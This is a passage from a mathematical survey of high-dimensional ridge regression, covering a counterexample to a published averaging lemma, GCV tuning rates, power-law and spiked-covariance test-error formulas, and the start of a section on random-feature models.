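| Form of the bound | Overshoot it allows | Probability of a larger error | Covers the largest of n such errors |
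|---|---|---|---|
| ≺ n^(−1/2) | n^ε, for any ε > 0 | below any power of 1/n, for n beyond an unknown size | yes |
| O_P(n^(−1/2)) | an unspecified constant K(δ) | δ, which does not shrink with n | no |
| Explicit inequality | a number one can compute | a number one can compute | yes, by adding the n probabilities |

An O_P bound can hold under much weaker assumptions because it does not have to control extremely rare events. Stark and Dörnemann need only fourth moments. Their theorem also covers the cases between a single direction and a full trace. For the average of uᵀRu over k fixed orthogonal unit vectors u, the error is of order 1/√(nk). However, O_P bounds on single examples do not combine into a bound on all of them, so proofs must handle maxima and suprema separately.

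Some arguments have to turn a law stated with ≺ into a bound on one explicit event. Lu (2026), in *Optimal Linear Functional Estimation for Proportionally High-Dimensional Linear Models*, estimates a single combination vᵀβ of the weights when p > n and Σ is unknown. The estimator is an integral around a circle in the complex plane, and at each point μ of the circle it needs the value of vᵀΣ(Σ − μI)⁻¹β. By the anisotropic local law this is close to

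(1/n)·vᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ/n − wI)⁻¹y,

where w solves m(w) = −1/μ. The function m involves the unknown Σ, so Lu solves the equation with its empirical counterpart, the Stieltjes transform of the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/n.

Because the solution ŵ(μ) is random and the integral uses it at every μ, a bound at each fixed z is not enough. Lu proves that for every D and all large n, with probability at least 1 − Cn^(−D), a single continuous function ŵ solves the equation on the entire circle. The grid argument is the usual way to get such a statement from a law at fixed z. On the remaining event Lu sets ŵ to zero, since the theorem concerns a mean squared error, which averages over all outcomes, and the estimator must therefore be defined there too.

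Lu shows that the best achievable mean squared error is of order n^(−α), up to constants in both directions, so a proof of this rate cannot lose a factor of n^ε. The exponent depends on γ and on the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues allowed for Σ. If γ = 10 and that ratio is 100, α is about 0.08, and n^(−α) is 0.47 at n = 10⁴. An extra factor of n^0.1 would raise it to 1.2. Such a proof can use ≺ to handle rare events and smaller terms, but it needs a bound on the leading error that is sharp up to a constant.

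## A published lemma that proved false

The averaging step matters most for the bias, which depends on the resolvent along the single direction β. With Gaussian inputs, Σ = I, γ = 1/2, λ = 0.1 and ‖β‖ = 1, the product (xᵢᵀβ)(βᵀR₋ᵢxᵢ) for one training example has a mean of 1.48 and a standard deviation of about 2.4, however large n is. The n deviations from the mean are not independent. If they were, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.17 at n = 200.

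In *Spectral convergence for a general class of random matrices* (2011), Rubio and Mestre published a general lemma on this kind of cancellation. They used it to prove that the resolvents of a large class of random matrices have deterministic equivalents, with applications to signal processing in mind. Their theorem gives almost sure convergence for every test matrix with bounded trace norm (the sum of the singular values). These include ββᵀ, which made the theorem attractive in regression theory. In October 2026, Stark and Dörnemann published a counterexample to the lemma.

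### The lemma and the gap in its proof

Let x₁, …, xₙ be independent vectors whose p entries are independent and identically distributed, with mean zero, variance one and slightly more than four finite moments. For each i, let Cᵢ be a p × p matrix that may depend on every example except xᵢ, and suppose that the trace norms of all the Cᵢ stay below a fixed constant. According to the lemma (Lemma 4 in the paper),

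(1/n)·Σᵢ Yᵢ → 0 almost surely, where Yᵢ = xᵢᵀCᵢxᵢ − tr(Cᵢ).

When Σ = I, the bias calculation uses the matrix Cᵢ = ββᵀR₋ᵢ, whose trace norm is at most ‖β‖²/λ. But the lemma covers far more than resolvents, because Cᵢ can depend on the other examples in any way.

The proof treats the Yᵢ as martingale differences, meaning that the first i examples determine Yᵢ and that Yᵢ has mean zero given the first i − 1. Such terms are uncorrelated because, if i < k, the first k − 1 examples fix Yᵢ and Yₖ then averages to zero over xₖ, so YᵢYₖ has mean zero. Burkholder's inequality extends this to higher moments, and the average of n such terms of bounded size is about 1/√n. *Performance analysis and optimal selection of large mean-variance portfolios under estimation risk* (2011) gives Burkholder's inequality and an averaging theorem that follows from it, both explicitly for martingale differences.

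In the lemma, each Yᵢ has mean zero given all the other examples. But Cᵢ may depend on xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ, so the first i examples need not determine Yᵢ. Reordering the examples does not help when every Cᵢ depends on all the other examples. Averaging YᵢYₖ over xₖ then need not give zero, because Yᵢ also depends on xₖ.

The proof would be correct if each Cᵢ depended only on x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, but regression theory needs the lemma for leave-one-out resolvents, which don't satisfy that condition.

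### A counterexample with random signs

Stark and Dörnemann show that the lemma itself is false, even for p = 2, so the problem is not only a gap in the proof.

Let each input be xᵢ = (aᵢ, bᵢ), where aᵢ and bᵢ are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability. The entries have mean zero and variance one, and they are bounded, so all their moments are finite. The product sᵢ = aᵢbᵢ is also 1 or −1 with equal probability. Let tᵢ be the product of all the sₖ except sᵢ, and let Cᵢ be the 2 × 2 matrix with zeros on the diagonal and tᵢ/2 off the diagonal.

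This choice meets every condition of the lemma. The matrix Cᵢ does not involve xᵢ, and both of its singular values are 1/2, so its trace norm is 1. Its trace is zero, and therefore

Yᵢ = xᵢᵀCᵢxᵢ = tᵢaᵢbᵢ = tᵢsᵢ = s₁s₂⋯sₙ.

The right-hand side is the same for every i, so all n terms equal the same random sign. Their average is also that sign, so its absolute value is 1 for every n.

For the examples (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), the signs sᵢ are 1, −1 and 1, with product −1. The values of tᵢ are −1, 1 and −1, so sᵢtᵢ = −1 for each example.

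Given the other examples, each term is still a fair coin toss, as the proof assumed. But any two terms have correlation 1, and replacing one example can flip all n terms.

Stark and Dörnemann extend the counterexample to any p ≥ 2, including the proportional regime, by appending more random signs to each input and padding each Cᵢ with zeros, which leaves every Yᵢ unchanged. Stronger moment assumptions would not make the lemma true, since random signs already satisfy all of them.

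### Why resolvents behave better

Because xᵢ and Cᵢ are independent, each error is zero on average, but the errors cancel only if no single example has much influence on the other terms. Leave-one-out resolvents meet this condition.

Take Cᵢ = ββᵀR₋ᵢ again, and let Yᵢ′ be the same term after the removal of a further example k from the resolvent. By the Sherman–Morrison formula, the removal changes βᵀR₋ᵢxᵢ by

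(βᵀR₋ᵢₖxₖ)(xₖᵀR₋ᵢₖxᵢ)/(n + xₖᵀR₋ᵢₖxₖ),

where R₋ᵢₖ is the resolvent without either example. For fixed λ and β, the first factor is of order 1. The second is an inner product of two independent p-dimensional vectors, which is of order √p. The denominator is at least n, so Yᵢ − Yᵢ′ is of order √p/n, or 1/√n in the proportional regime. In the random-sign example, the same removal deletes the factor sₖ, which changes Yᵢ by 2 half of the time, whatever n is.

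The rest of the repair uses the fluctuation-averaging argument from the previous section, with larger errors. Each Yᵢ now has a mean square of order 1, and E[YᵢYₖ] is of order 1/n for i ≠ k. The average of the Yᵢ therefore has a mean square of order 1/n, as it would if the Yᵢ were independent.

Stark and Dörnemann prove this for any Cᵢ of the form ER₋ᵢF, where E and F are non-random matrices, one with bounded eigenvalues or singular values and the other with a bounded Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F. They also prove a version with two resolvents, Cᵢ = R₋ᵢΘR₋ᵢ, which they need to replace Σ by Σ̂ in the bias.

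Their bound needs only bounded fourth moments, but it gives convergence in probability, whereas Rubio and Mestre asserted almost sure convergence. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, almost sure convergence follows if the probabilities of a large error have a finite sum over n. A mean square of order 1/n doesn't guarantee this, because the sum of 1/n diverges. With bounded eighth moments, Stark and Dörnemann show that the mean fourth power of the average is at most a constant times 1/n², which has a finite sum.

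The fourth power expands into products of four terms. The argument splits each term into pieces according to which of the other three examples it depends on, and each such dependence shrinks a piece by a factor of about 1/√n. If an example occurs only once among the four indices, the product averages to zero unless another piece depends on that example. When all four examples are different, every product with a nonzero average therefore has at least four factors of 1/√n, so its size is at most about n⁻². There are about n⁴ such products, and dividing their sum by the n⁴ from the average leaves at most about n⁻².

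A bound at one λ must also extend to a whole interval. The grid argument of the previous section relied on the very small failure probabilities of stochastic domination, which fourth moments are not enough to guarantee. Stark and Dörnemann instead use the analyticity of the averages as functions of λ. For analytic functions, the mean of the largest squared value on a compact set is at most a constant times the largest mean square on a slightly bigger set.

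Martingales can still control the fluctuations if one chooses the sequence differently. *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) takes the full random quantity, averages it over examples i + 1 to n, and follows the result as i grows from 0 to n. The i-th value depends only on the first i examples, so the successive changes are martingale differences. They control how far the quantity is from its mean, and a leave-one-out calculation compares the mean with the deterministic equivalent. *Resolvent convergence under heterogeneous second-moment profiles and quadratic-form control* (2021) bounds the fluctuations by replacing one example at a time with an independent copy.

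### Rates for ridge regression and its tuning

The repaired averaging step leads to the ridge bound from the first section, O_P(‖β‖²/√n + σ²/n), which bounds the largest error over any fixed interval of positive λ. It allows a singular Σ and γ = 1, which the theorem of Hastie and colleagues in the previous section excludes, and it allows the entries of z to have different distributions. It does not cover a penalty that shrinks with n.

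Stark and Dörnemann also bound the excess test error from choosing λ by GCV, the estimate of test error obtained by rescaling the training error. They compare GCV(λ) with L(λ), the test error of the model fitted to the actual training labels, with no averaging over the label noise. If ‖β‖ is bounded and the noise entries are independent of X and of each other, with bounded fourth moments, then the largest gap between GCV(λ) and L(λ) over the interval is O_P(n^(−1/2)).

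The cost of tuning follows in one line. Let δ be that largest gap, λ̂ the minimiser of GCV and λ* the minimiser of L. Then

L(λ̂) ≤ GCV(λ̂) + δ ≤ GCV(λ*) + δ ≤ L(λ*) + 2δ.

So tuning λ by GCV gives a test error at most O_P(n^(−1/2)) above that of the best λ in the interval. For the related problem of estimating the inverse covariance matrix by a multiple of R, Stark and Dörnemann measure the loss by a normalised trace, and data-driven tuning then increases the loss by only O_P(1/n) over the best tuning.

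### Earlier results that used the lemma

Stark and Dörnemann name four works that apply or adapt Lemma 4, two of them on regression. They stress that the counterexample does not show that these works' conclusions are false. The averaging step in each proof needs its own justification, and how much of that justification is missing depends on the quantity.

Dobriban and Sheng (2018), in *Distributed linear regression by averaging*, studied least squares on data split across k machines. Each machine fits its own share, and a central server takes a weighted average of the fitted weights. For inputs x = Σ^{1/2}z, with the best choice of averaging weights, the error of the weights fitted to all the data, divided by the error of the distributed weights, is approximately

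(n − kp)/(n − p).

The same ratio for test error is 1/(1 + p²(k − 1)/(n(n − kp))). With n = 10,000, p = 100 and k = 50, the ratio is 0.51 for the error in the weights and 0.99 for the test error. Splitting the data nearly doubles the error in the weights but raises the test error by only 1%, because most of the test error is label noise that no estimator can remove.

These formulas rest on the equivalence of Σ̂⁻¹ and Σ⁻¹/(1 − γ), which Dobriban and Sheng derive from the work of Rubio and Mestre. Much of the result holds even if the errors don't cancel, because the total error in the weights is a trace, and for traces each quadratic-form error is small on its own. But confidence intervals for a single weight depend on one diagonal entry of Σ̂⁻¹, where the errors must cancel.

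The repaired theorem, which applies at every λ > 0, extends to λ = 0 with a short extra argument. If the smallest eigenvalue s of Σ̂ stays bounded away from zero as n grows, then (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ differs from Σ̂⁻¹ by at most λ/s² in operator norm. One can therefore take n to infinity first and then let λ go to zero.

Dobriban and Sheng also allow elliptical data, in which each example has its own scale. Stark and Dörnemann assume a common covariance for all examples, so their theorem does not apply to elliptical data. The 2026 version of *Resolvent convergence under heterogeneous second-moment profiles and quadratic-form control* allows a different covariance for each example and should provide the missing step for λ > 0.

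For GCV, Patil, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Consistency of Cross-Validation Estimators for High-Dimensional Ridge Regression*, proved almost sure convergence to the test error, uniformly in λ. Their proof centres on the equivalence

RΣ ≈ RΣ̂/(1 − tr(RΣ̂)/n),

which replaces the unknown Σ by the observed Σ̂. Proving it takes the averaging step, which Patil and colleagues justified with an adaptation of Lemma 4. The new bound gives their conclusion independently for λ in a fixed positive interval, though in probability rather than almost surely.

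Their theorem also covers λ = 0 and some negative penalties, down to −(√γ − 1)² times a lower bound on the eigenvalues of Σ. Negative penalties are useful when strong directions carry the signal, because the weak directions already act as a penalty, which is sometimes too large. In simulations with n = 6,000 and p = 12,000, Patil and colleagues found that GCV tracked the test error closely over the whole range, whether the signal lay along the top or the bottom eigenvector of Σ. Stark and Dörnemann do not treat this range. A proof could probably use the fact that GCV and the test error are both analytic in λ, since bounded analytic functions that converge to zero at all positive λ also converge to zero at nearby values.

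Many more works use the main theorem of Rubio and Mestre without using the lemma directly. *Ridge Regression* (2019) differentiates the theorem's equivalent for R with respect to λ to obtain one for Σ̂R², the matrix that appears in the variance. The ridgeless formula of Hastie and colleagues also relies on the theorem. Stark and Dörnemann separately prove the theorem's conclusion for x = Σ^{1/2}z and λ > 0, assuming bounded eighth moments. With only bounded fourth moments, they prove convergence in probability. The original theorem also allows a non-random matrix added to the sample covariance matrix and unequal weights on the examples, but their proof does not extend to these cases.

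The test-error formula never depended on the lemma alone. With the random β of Dobriban and Wager, the bias is a trace. For a fixed β and inputs whose moments are all finite, the anisotropic local law gives a separate proof.

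## Power-law spectra and dominant directions

The test-error theorem of Hastie and colleagues assumes that the eigenvalues of Σ and the average of their inverses both stay below a constant. Two common kinds of data break these assumptions. In one, the eigenvalues fall off as a power law, so they have no positive lower bound, and there may be infinitely many of them. In the other, one direction has far more variance than the rest. The general formula for ridge regression still predicts the test error correctly in most of these cases, but the predictions are quite different from those for white noise, and the proofs need different tools.

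### How fast the error falls

Let the eigenvalues of Σ be ηₖ = k^(−α) for k = 1, 2, 3, …, with α > 1 so that the total variance is finite. Let the signal variance in direction k be ηₖβₖ² = k^(−δ), with δ > 1 so that the total signal variance is also finite.

Without a penalty, the effective ridge κ solves df₁(κ) = n, and here

df₁(κ) = Σₖ 1/(1 + κk^α).

The terms are close to 1 while k is well below κ^(−1/α) and fade beyond it, so the sum is roughly κ^(−1/α). Replacing the sum with an integral gives the constant, C = (π/α)/sin(π/α), and therefore

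κ ≈ (C/n)^α.

The model fits about n directions, so κ is comparable to the n-th eigenvalue.

With noiseless labels, the predicted test error is

Σₖ k^(−δ)·[κk^α/(1 + κk^α)]², divided by 1 − df₂/n.

The denominator tends to a constant, so the sum sets the rate. Directions far beyond the n-th are hardly learned at all. Their signal variance adds up to about n^(−(δ−1)). Directions well before the n-th are learned except for a fraction κk^α, and they contribute κ²·Σ k^(2α−δ). If δ < 2α + 1, the largest terms of that sum are those with k near n, and the result is again of order n^(−(δ−1)). If δ > 2α + 1, the first few directions dominate and the result is of order κ², or n^(−2α). Hence

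noiseless test error ∝ n^(−min(δ − 1, 2α)),

with an extra factor of log n when δ = 2α + 1. Atanasov and colleagues derive the same exponent in the notation of kernel regression, where α is the capacity exponent and r = (δ − 1)/(2α) the source exponent.

The cap at 2α arises because ridge regression shrinks even the strongest direction by a fraction of about κ. The error therefore cannot fall faster than κ², however simple the target.

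If all the weights βₖ equal 1, the sum in the numerator is κ(df₁ − df₂). Since df₁ = n, the test error is then exactly nκ for any spectrum. For a power law this is of order n^(−(α−1)).

### Why interpolation multiplies label noise by α

Label noise enters the formula as σ²/(1 − df₂/n). The earlier identity df₂ = d/dκ[κ·df₁(κ)] gives the denominator at once. Since df₁ is proportional to κ^(−1/α), the product κ·df₁ is proportional to κ^(1−1/α), and so

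df₂ = (1 − 1/α)·df₁.

Without a penalty, df₁ = n, so 1 − df₂/n = 1/α. The noise then contributes ασ² to the total test error. Of this, σ² is unavoidable, and the remaining (α − 1)σ² comes from fitting the noise and does not shrink as n grows. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) obtains the same ratio, df₂/n = 1 − 1/α, for kernel ridge regression on inputs with power-law variances.

For α = 2 the sums have closed forms. Up to exponentially small terms, κ = (π/(2n + 1))² and the noise multiplier is 4n/(2n + 1).

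| n | Noiseless error, δ = 2 | Noiseless error, δ = 4 | Noiseless error, δ = 8 | Noise multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.90 |
| 100 | 0.024 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.00 |

A tenfold increase in n divides the three errors by about 10, 1,000 and 10,000, as the exponents 1, 3 and 4 predict.

Faster decay increases the test error from label noise because it leaves fewer low-variance directions to absorb the noise. A model that fits its labels exactly also fits their noise. If it can spread that noise thinly over many low-variance directions, the noise has little effect on test predictions. When the decay exponent α is large, the eigenvalues beyond the n-th are too small to absorb much noise, and the model behaves as if it had exactly n features.

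Mallinar and co-authors (2022) call overfitting benign if the excess test error of an interpolating model tends to zero, tempered if it tends to a positive finite number, and catastrophic if it grows without bound. A power law with α > 1 gives tempered overfitting. A spectrum such as ηₖ = 1/(k(1 + log k)²) decays just fast enough for the total variance to be finite, and for it Cheng and Montanari (2024), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, prove benign overfitting at a small ridge penalty. The excess error from noise falls very slowly, as about σ²/log n, and is still 0.07σ² at a million examples. For the much faster decay ηₖ = e^(−k), df₁ is about log(1/κ), df₂ is df₁ − 1, and the multiplier is n. The formula therefore predicts catastrophic overfitting, though it is not reliable so close to a peak.

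A penalty removes the plateau. Write ρ = λ/κ, which lies between 0 and 1. Then df₁ = n(1 − ρ), and the noise multiplier drops from α to α/(1 + (α − 1)ρ). For it to approach 1, λ has to shrink more slowly than n^(−α). In that case κ ≈ λ and the model fits about λ^(−1/α) directions, so with m = min(δ − 1, 2α) the excess test error is of order

λ^(m/α) + σ²·λ^(−1/α)/n.

The two terms balance at λ = n^(−α/(1+m)), where both are of order n^(−m/(1+m)), which always decays more slowly than 1/n. In the table's third column, the noiseless error falls as n⁻³, but once noise matters, even the best λ gives only n^(−3/4).

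Atanasov and colleagues sort these cases into four regimes, which Cui and co-authors had found earlier. With little or no penalty, the error first falls as n^(−m) and then flattens at (α − 1)σ². With a larger penalty, either the shrinkage term or the noise term of the last formula dominates. For α = δ = 2 and σ² = 0.01, an unpenalised model reaches its plateau at about n = 250, after which more data barely reduces its error.

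### Scaling laws in linear models

The test loss of large language models also follows power laws, falling with a small exponent as the number of training tokens or parameters grows. Atanasov and colleagues quote exponents below about 0.1 from Kaplan and co-authors' 2020 measurements. Linear regression is the simplest setting in which such a law can be calculated.

Maloney, Roberts and Sully proposed a model of this kind in 2022, with power-law inputs and a regression fitted on only p random combinations of them. As *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026) summarises their result, the best achievable loss is proportional to (1/n + 1/p)^(α−1), where α is again the exponent of the eigenvalues. The loss therefore scales with the same exponent in n and p, and whichever is smaller limits the model. For unlimited p this agrees with the nκ calculation. In their model every input coordinate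 is active in every example. The 2026 paper also studies sparse inputs. For some of these the two exponents stay equal, and for others they can differ.

In the linear theory, the exponent is a property of the data and the target. It does not change with more data, or with more parameters once there are enough of them. An exponent of 0.1 would require δ = 1.1, which would put about a quarter of the target's variance beyond the first million directions. Halving the error would then take about a thousand times as much data.

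The analogy between language models and linear regression on fixed features is loose in at least two ways, though. Language models are trained on a different loss, and they learn their features, which can change α and δ during training.

The theory is more directly useful for kernels and frozen features, where the spectrum is fixed, can be measured, and is sometimes known in advance. For example, *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (2025) proves that for Gaussian inputs whose variances decay with exponent α > 1, the eigenvalues of polynomial kernels decay with the same exponent.

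### Proofs without a dimension

The additive error bound in the theorem of Hastie and colleagues is a second obstacle here, besides the condition on the inverse eigenvalues. For δ = 4 and n = 1,000, the predicted error is 6 × 10⁻⁹, whereas n^(−1/2) is 0.03, so a bound of order n^(−1/2) on the difference between the actual and predicted errors would be useless. A theorem for this case has to bound the ratio of the actual error to the predicted one.

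The quadratic-form step can still be accurate with infinitely many features, because the earlier estimate of its error depends on the number of directions the model fits, which is about n here. For Gaussian inputs and no penalty, the estimated relative error is √(2(α − 1)/n). For α = 2, this is 14% at n = 100 and 1.4% at n = 10,000.

Cheng and Montanari turn this observation into a theory they call dimension-free. They fix the distribution of the inputs, let n vary, and give bounds that do not involve p. For power-law spectra and a penalty of order n^(−α), the relative error is about 1/n for the predicted variance and about 1/√n for the predicted bias, up to factors of small powers of n. The theory requires three conditions, each of which has a drawback.

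**Concentration.** For every fixed matrix A, the quadratic form must satisfy the Hanson–Wright inequality

P(|xᵀAx − tr(ΣA)| > t) ≤ 2·exp(−c·min(t²/(K⁴F²), t/(K²M))),

where F and M are the Frobenius norm and the largest singular value of Σ^{1/2}AΣ^{1/2}, K measures how heavy the tails of the inputs are, and c is a universal constant. Inputs x = Σ^{1/2}z satisfy it if the entries of z are independent with tails no heavier than Gaussian ones. So do some inputs with dependent entries, for example those with a strongly log-concave density. The condition is much stronger than the fourth moments that suffice for Stark and Dörnemann. It also excludes most nonlinear kernels on a sphere, as *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* points out, because their weaker eigenfunctions are high-degree polynomials with heavy tails.

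**Intrinsic dimension.** Let d be the smallest number, at least n, such that

ηₖ + ηₖ₊₁ + ηₖ₊₂ + … ≤ d·ηₖ for every k up to n.

For each of the first n directions, the total variance in all later directions is at most d times the variance in that direction. For a power law, d is about n/(α − 1), or n if that is larger. For white noise, d is p. The simplest version of the theorem covers the variance part of the test error for d up to about n^1.32 and the bias part for d up to about n^1.16. It therefore doesn't cover white noise with p = n², although nothing suggests that the formula fails there. It also requires eigenvalues with indices proportional to n to be of similar size, which rules out exponentially decaying spectra.

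The bias theorem requires a smooth target, in the sense that Σₖ βₖ²/ηₖ is finite. For power laws this means δ > 2α + 1, the range in which the error exponent is capped at 2α. The theorem therefore does not cover targets whose error exponent is δ − 1. Cheng and Montanari call the condition an artefact of the proof.

*A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* removes the third condition. For inputs that concentrate, it predicts the test error with a relative accuracy of n^(−1/2), up to logarithms, for every target of finite variance. What it pays is a dependence on the penalty. The bound contains the sixth power of

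1 + η_{⌊cn⌋}·d·√(log d)/(nλ), for a small constant c.

For a power law this factor is at most logarithmic in n when λ is of order n^(−α), but for smaller λ the bound worsens as λ⁻⁶. To cover λ = 0, the theorem treats the weakest directions as a penalty, since their combined contribution to the matrix XXᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity. For a power law this works when α < 3/2, because the tail of the spectrum is then heavy enough. For steeper spectra the noiseless exponent without a penalty remains a prediction. The noise multiplier is better established, since Cheng and Montanari prove the ridgeless variance formula for every α > 1, with a relative error of order n^(−1/15), a rate that could probably be much improved. In their simulations with Gaussian inputs and no penalty, both bias and variance followed the formula.

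The same work on kernels also weakens the concentration condition, requiring concentration only along the strong directions and handling the weak ones collectively. The weaker condition covers kernels that depend on the inner product of two inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere in D dimensions, with a relative error of at most order D^(−1/4), up to logarithms. Although this rate is 0.45 at D = 24, the simulated errors in that dimension followed the predicted curves closely for up to 20,000 examples, including several peaks. Some condition of this sort is necessary, because some kernels have a test error that never settles near any fixed value, however large n is.

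Bounds on a ratio are also useful for tuning. The work proves that, when its conditions hold at λ = 0, GCV approximates the test error with small relative error, uniformly over all penalties λ ≥ 0. Choosing λ by GCV then gives a test error only a small fraction above the best achievable error, even if that error is tiny.

Later papers have extended the method. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, treat a model whose p features are randomly sampled, with a relative error of order n^(−1/2) + p^(−1/2) up to logarithms. They acknowledge that many nonlinear features violate their concentration assumption. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) relies on similar conditions on concentration and intrinsic dimension.

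The most general version so far, in Cheng's *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters* (November 2026), covers any estimator that multiplies each eigendirection of Σ̂ by an analytic function of its eigenvalue. These estimators include continuous-time gradient descent stopped early and ridge regression with a negative penalty. The proof passes between the sample and population covariances one example at a time, adjusting the spectral parameter at each step to cancel the leading average change. Cheng also shows that the formula describes the histogram of sample eigenvalues on scales somewhat finer than its overall width, which earlier dimension-free results did not show.

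### One direction much stronger than the rest

In a spiked covariance model, all directions have the same variance except one. Take

Σ = I + θ²uuᵀ,

where u is a unit vector, the spike direction, and θ² is the strength of the spike. The strength may be a constant, or it may grow with p. If θ² = p, the spike alone carries as much variance as all the other directions together, and the largest eigenvalue of Σ is unbounded.

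Li and Sonthalia (2025), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, calculate the limiting excess test error of the ridgeless estimator for this model, with θ² anywhere from a constant to a multiple of p. For γ < 1 it is σ²γ/(1 − γ), as for white noise. For γ > 1 it is

σ²/(γ − 1) + (1 − 1/γ)·[r² + b²·θ²(γ² − 2γ − θ²)/(θ² + γ)²],

where r is the length of β and b = βᵀu is its component along the spike. Their proof assumes that the inputs without the spike have a distribution that no rotation changes, which is nearly as strong as assuming Gaussian inputs. The result is a limit, without a rate.

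The general formula for ridge regression gives the same expression. One direction can add at most 1 to df₁ and df₂, which is negligible next to n, so κ = γ − 1 as for white noise, and only the signal along u remains to be accounted for. This explains why even an unbounded spike does not harm the prediction. A direction that strong is fitted almost perfectly, so it hardly enters the resolvent.

If β has length 1 and lies entirely along the spike, the noiseless part simplifies to

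γ(γ − 1)(1 + θ²)/(θ² + γ)².

For a target orthogonal to the spike, the error is 1 − 1/γ for every θ², which is 0.90 at γ = 10. For a target aligned with the spike, the error at γ = 10 is also 0.90 when θ² = 0, but it rises to 2.5 at θ² = 8, returns to 0.90 at θ² = 80 and falls to 0.09 at θ² = 1,000. In general, alignment with the spike lowers the error only if θ² > γ(γ − 2).

The spike becomes visible in the data at a different threshold, when θ² exceeds √γ and the largest eigenvalue of Σ̂ separates from the rest. This transition is named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. (Li and Sonthalia place it at (1 + √γ)², where the spike contributes as much to X as the other directions do.) At γ = 10, a spike of strength 20 stands out clearly from the other sample eigenvalues, but a target aligned with it is still harder to learn, in absolute terms, than an orthogonal one.

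### Benign, tempered and catastrophic spikes

Li and Sonthalia classify overfitting by the limit of the excess error when n and p go to infinity first, and then γ does. This differs from the limit in the power-law case, where Σ stays fixed. The label noise contributes nothing in the limit because σ²/(γ − 1) tends to zero, so the classification depends only on the signal. For β of length 1, the limits are as follows.

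| Spike strength | β along the spike | β orthogonal to it |
|---|---|---|
| θ² constant | 1 + θ² (tempered) | 1 (tempered) |
| θ² grows, but more slowly than γ² | infinite (catastrophic) | 1 (tempered) |
| θ² = φγ², with φ constant | 1/φ (tempered) | 1 (tempered) |
| θ² grows faster than γ², or θ² = p | 0 (benign) | 1 (tempered) |

If β lies only partly along the spike, the last row becomes 1 − b², which is tempered.

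Li and Sonthalia find it surprising that a stronger spike can turn tempered overfitting into catastrophic overfitting, since the problem seems to become less noisy. The surprise mostly disappears once the error is compared with the size of the signal. They hold β fixed while the spike grows, so the signal variance of an aligned target, 1 + θ², grows as well. The share of it that the model misses is

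γ(γ − 1)/(θ² + γ)²,

and this falls steadily as θ² increases. At γ = 10 and θ² = 8, the worst case above, the error of 2.5 is 28% of a signal variance of 9. So the model is learning, just not as fast as the target is growing. Near the lower end of the catastrophic range, say at θ² = √γ, the model misses nearly the whole signal, and the error diverges because the signal does. At θ² = γ it misses only about a quarter, but a quarter of a signal variance of 1 + γ still grows without bound.

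They also study targets that respond differently to the spike and to the remaining variation. The spike part of each input enters the label with a factor a₁, and the rest enters with a factor a₂. A linear model sees only the sum of the two parts, so it cannot reproduce such a target exactly. For Gaussian inputs the unexplained remainder is independent of x, and it acts as extra label noise of variance

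(a₁ − a₂)²·b²·θ²/(1 + θ²).

This accounts for two of their findings. The error peaks at γ = 1 even without label noise. Overfitting is also never benign when a₁ ≠ a₂, because the error for a very strong spike and an aligned target tends to (a₁ − a₂)². This limit equals the error of the best linear predictor, so interpolation adds no further error there.

More seriously, if the response to the spike differs between training and test data, the error diverges for a spike of strength p, because a fixed mistake in one weight is multiplied by a variance that grows without bound.

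Li and Sonthalia tested whether alignment can also hurt a nonlinear model by training three-layer neural networks on data of this kind and varying the angle between β and the spike. Alignment lowered the test error when a₁ = 1 but raised it when a₁ = 0.1 and when a₁ = 10. The linear theory has the same pattern, in which alignment helps over an intermediate range of a₁/a₂.

### A peak at more examples than parameters

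The peaks described so far occur at n = p or, with groups of strong and weak directions, at n < p. Spiked data with a ridge penalty can produce a peak at n > p.

Suppose the task is to recover a hidden number v from a noisy measurement x = vu + a, where v is a standard Gaussian and the p entries of a are independent Gaussians with variance 1/p. The training labels are the exact values of v, but the input noise a still prevents perfect recovery, and the best linear predictor has error 1/(p + 1). Fitting the data is therefore equivalent to regression with label noise of that variance.

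Now choose the weights b that minimise ‖y − Xb‖² + μ²‖b‖², with no factor 1/n in front of the first term. After rescaling the inputs so that the entries of a have variance one, this is ridge regression with λ = μ²γ. For large p the bias is negligible, and the isotropic variance formula gives

excess error ≈ [t/√(t² − 4γ) − 1]/(2(p + 1)), with t = 1 + γ + μ²γ.

This is largest when γ/t² is, which happens at γ = 1/(1 + μ²), or n = (1 + μ²)p.

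For p = 400 and μ = 1/2, the excess error peaks at n = 500. In units of 1/(p + 1), it is 0.35 at n = 200, 0.59 at n = 400, 0.62 at n = 500 and 0.10 at n = 4,000. The spike supplies the signal, but the penalty moves the peak. Because μ² stays fixed as n grows, λ = μ²p/n is larger at small n and suppresses the variance more strongly there. If λ is held fixed instead, the same formula peaks at γ = 1 + λ, where there are more parameters than examples.

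## Nonlinear random features

Most of the proofs so far assume inputs of the form x = Σ^{1/2}z, where z has independent entries. The features inside a neural network do not have this form, because the network passes its inputs through a nonlinear function. The simplest model with such features is random-feature regression, a two-layer network that keeps its random first-layer weights and trains only the last layer. Rahimi and Recht introduced it in 2007 as a faster substitute for kernel methods.

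### The model and its dependent coordinates

Let the raw input c be a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. The first layer is a p × d matrix F, drawn at random and then fixed, whose rows f₁, …, f_p have length one. An activation function φ, such as φ(t) = max(t, 0), acts on each output of this layer. The features are

xⱼ = φ(fⱼᵀc), for j = 1, …, p,

and the last layer is a ridge regression of the labels on x. The model has three sizes, d, p and n, and in the proportional regime all three grow together.

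The p features are functions of the same d numbers, so they constrain one another. For example, if φ is the sign function and the weights of a third feature are proportional to f₁ + f₂, the third feature must equal 1 whenever the first two do. Multiplying x by Σ^{−1/2} makes the features uncorrelated but does not remove these constraints.

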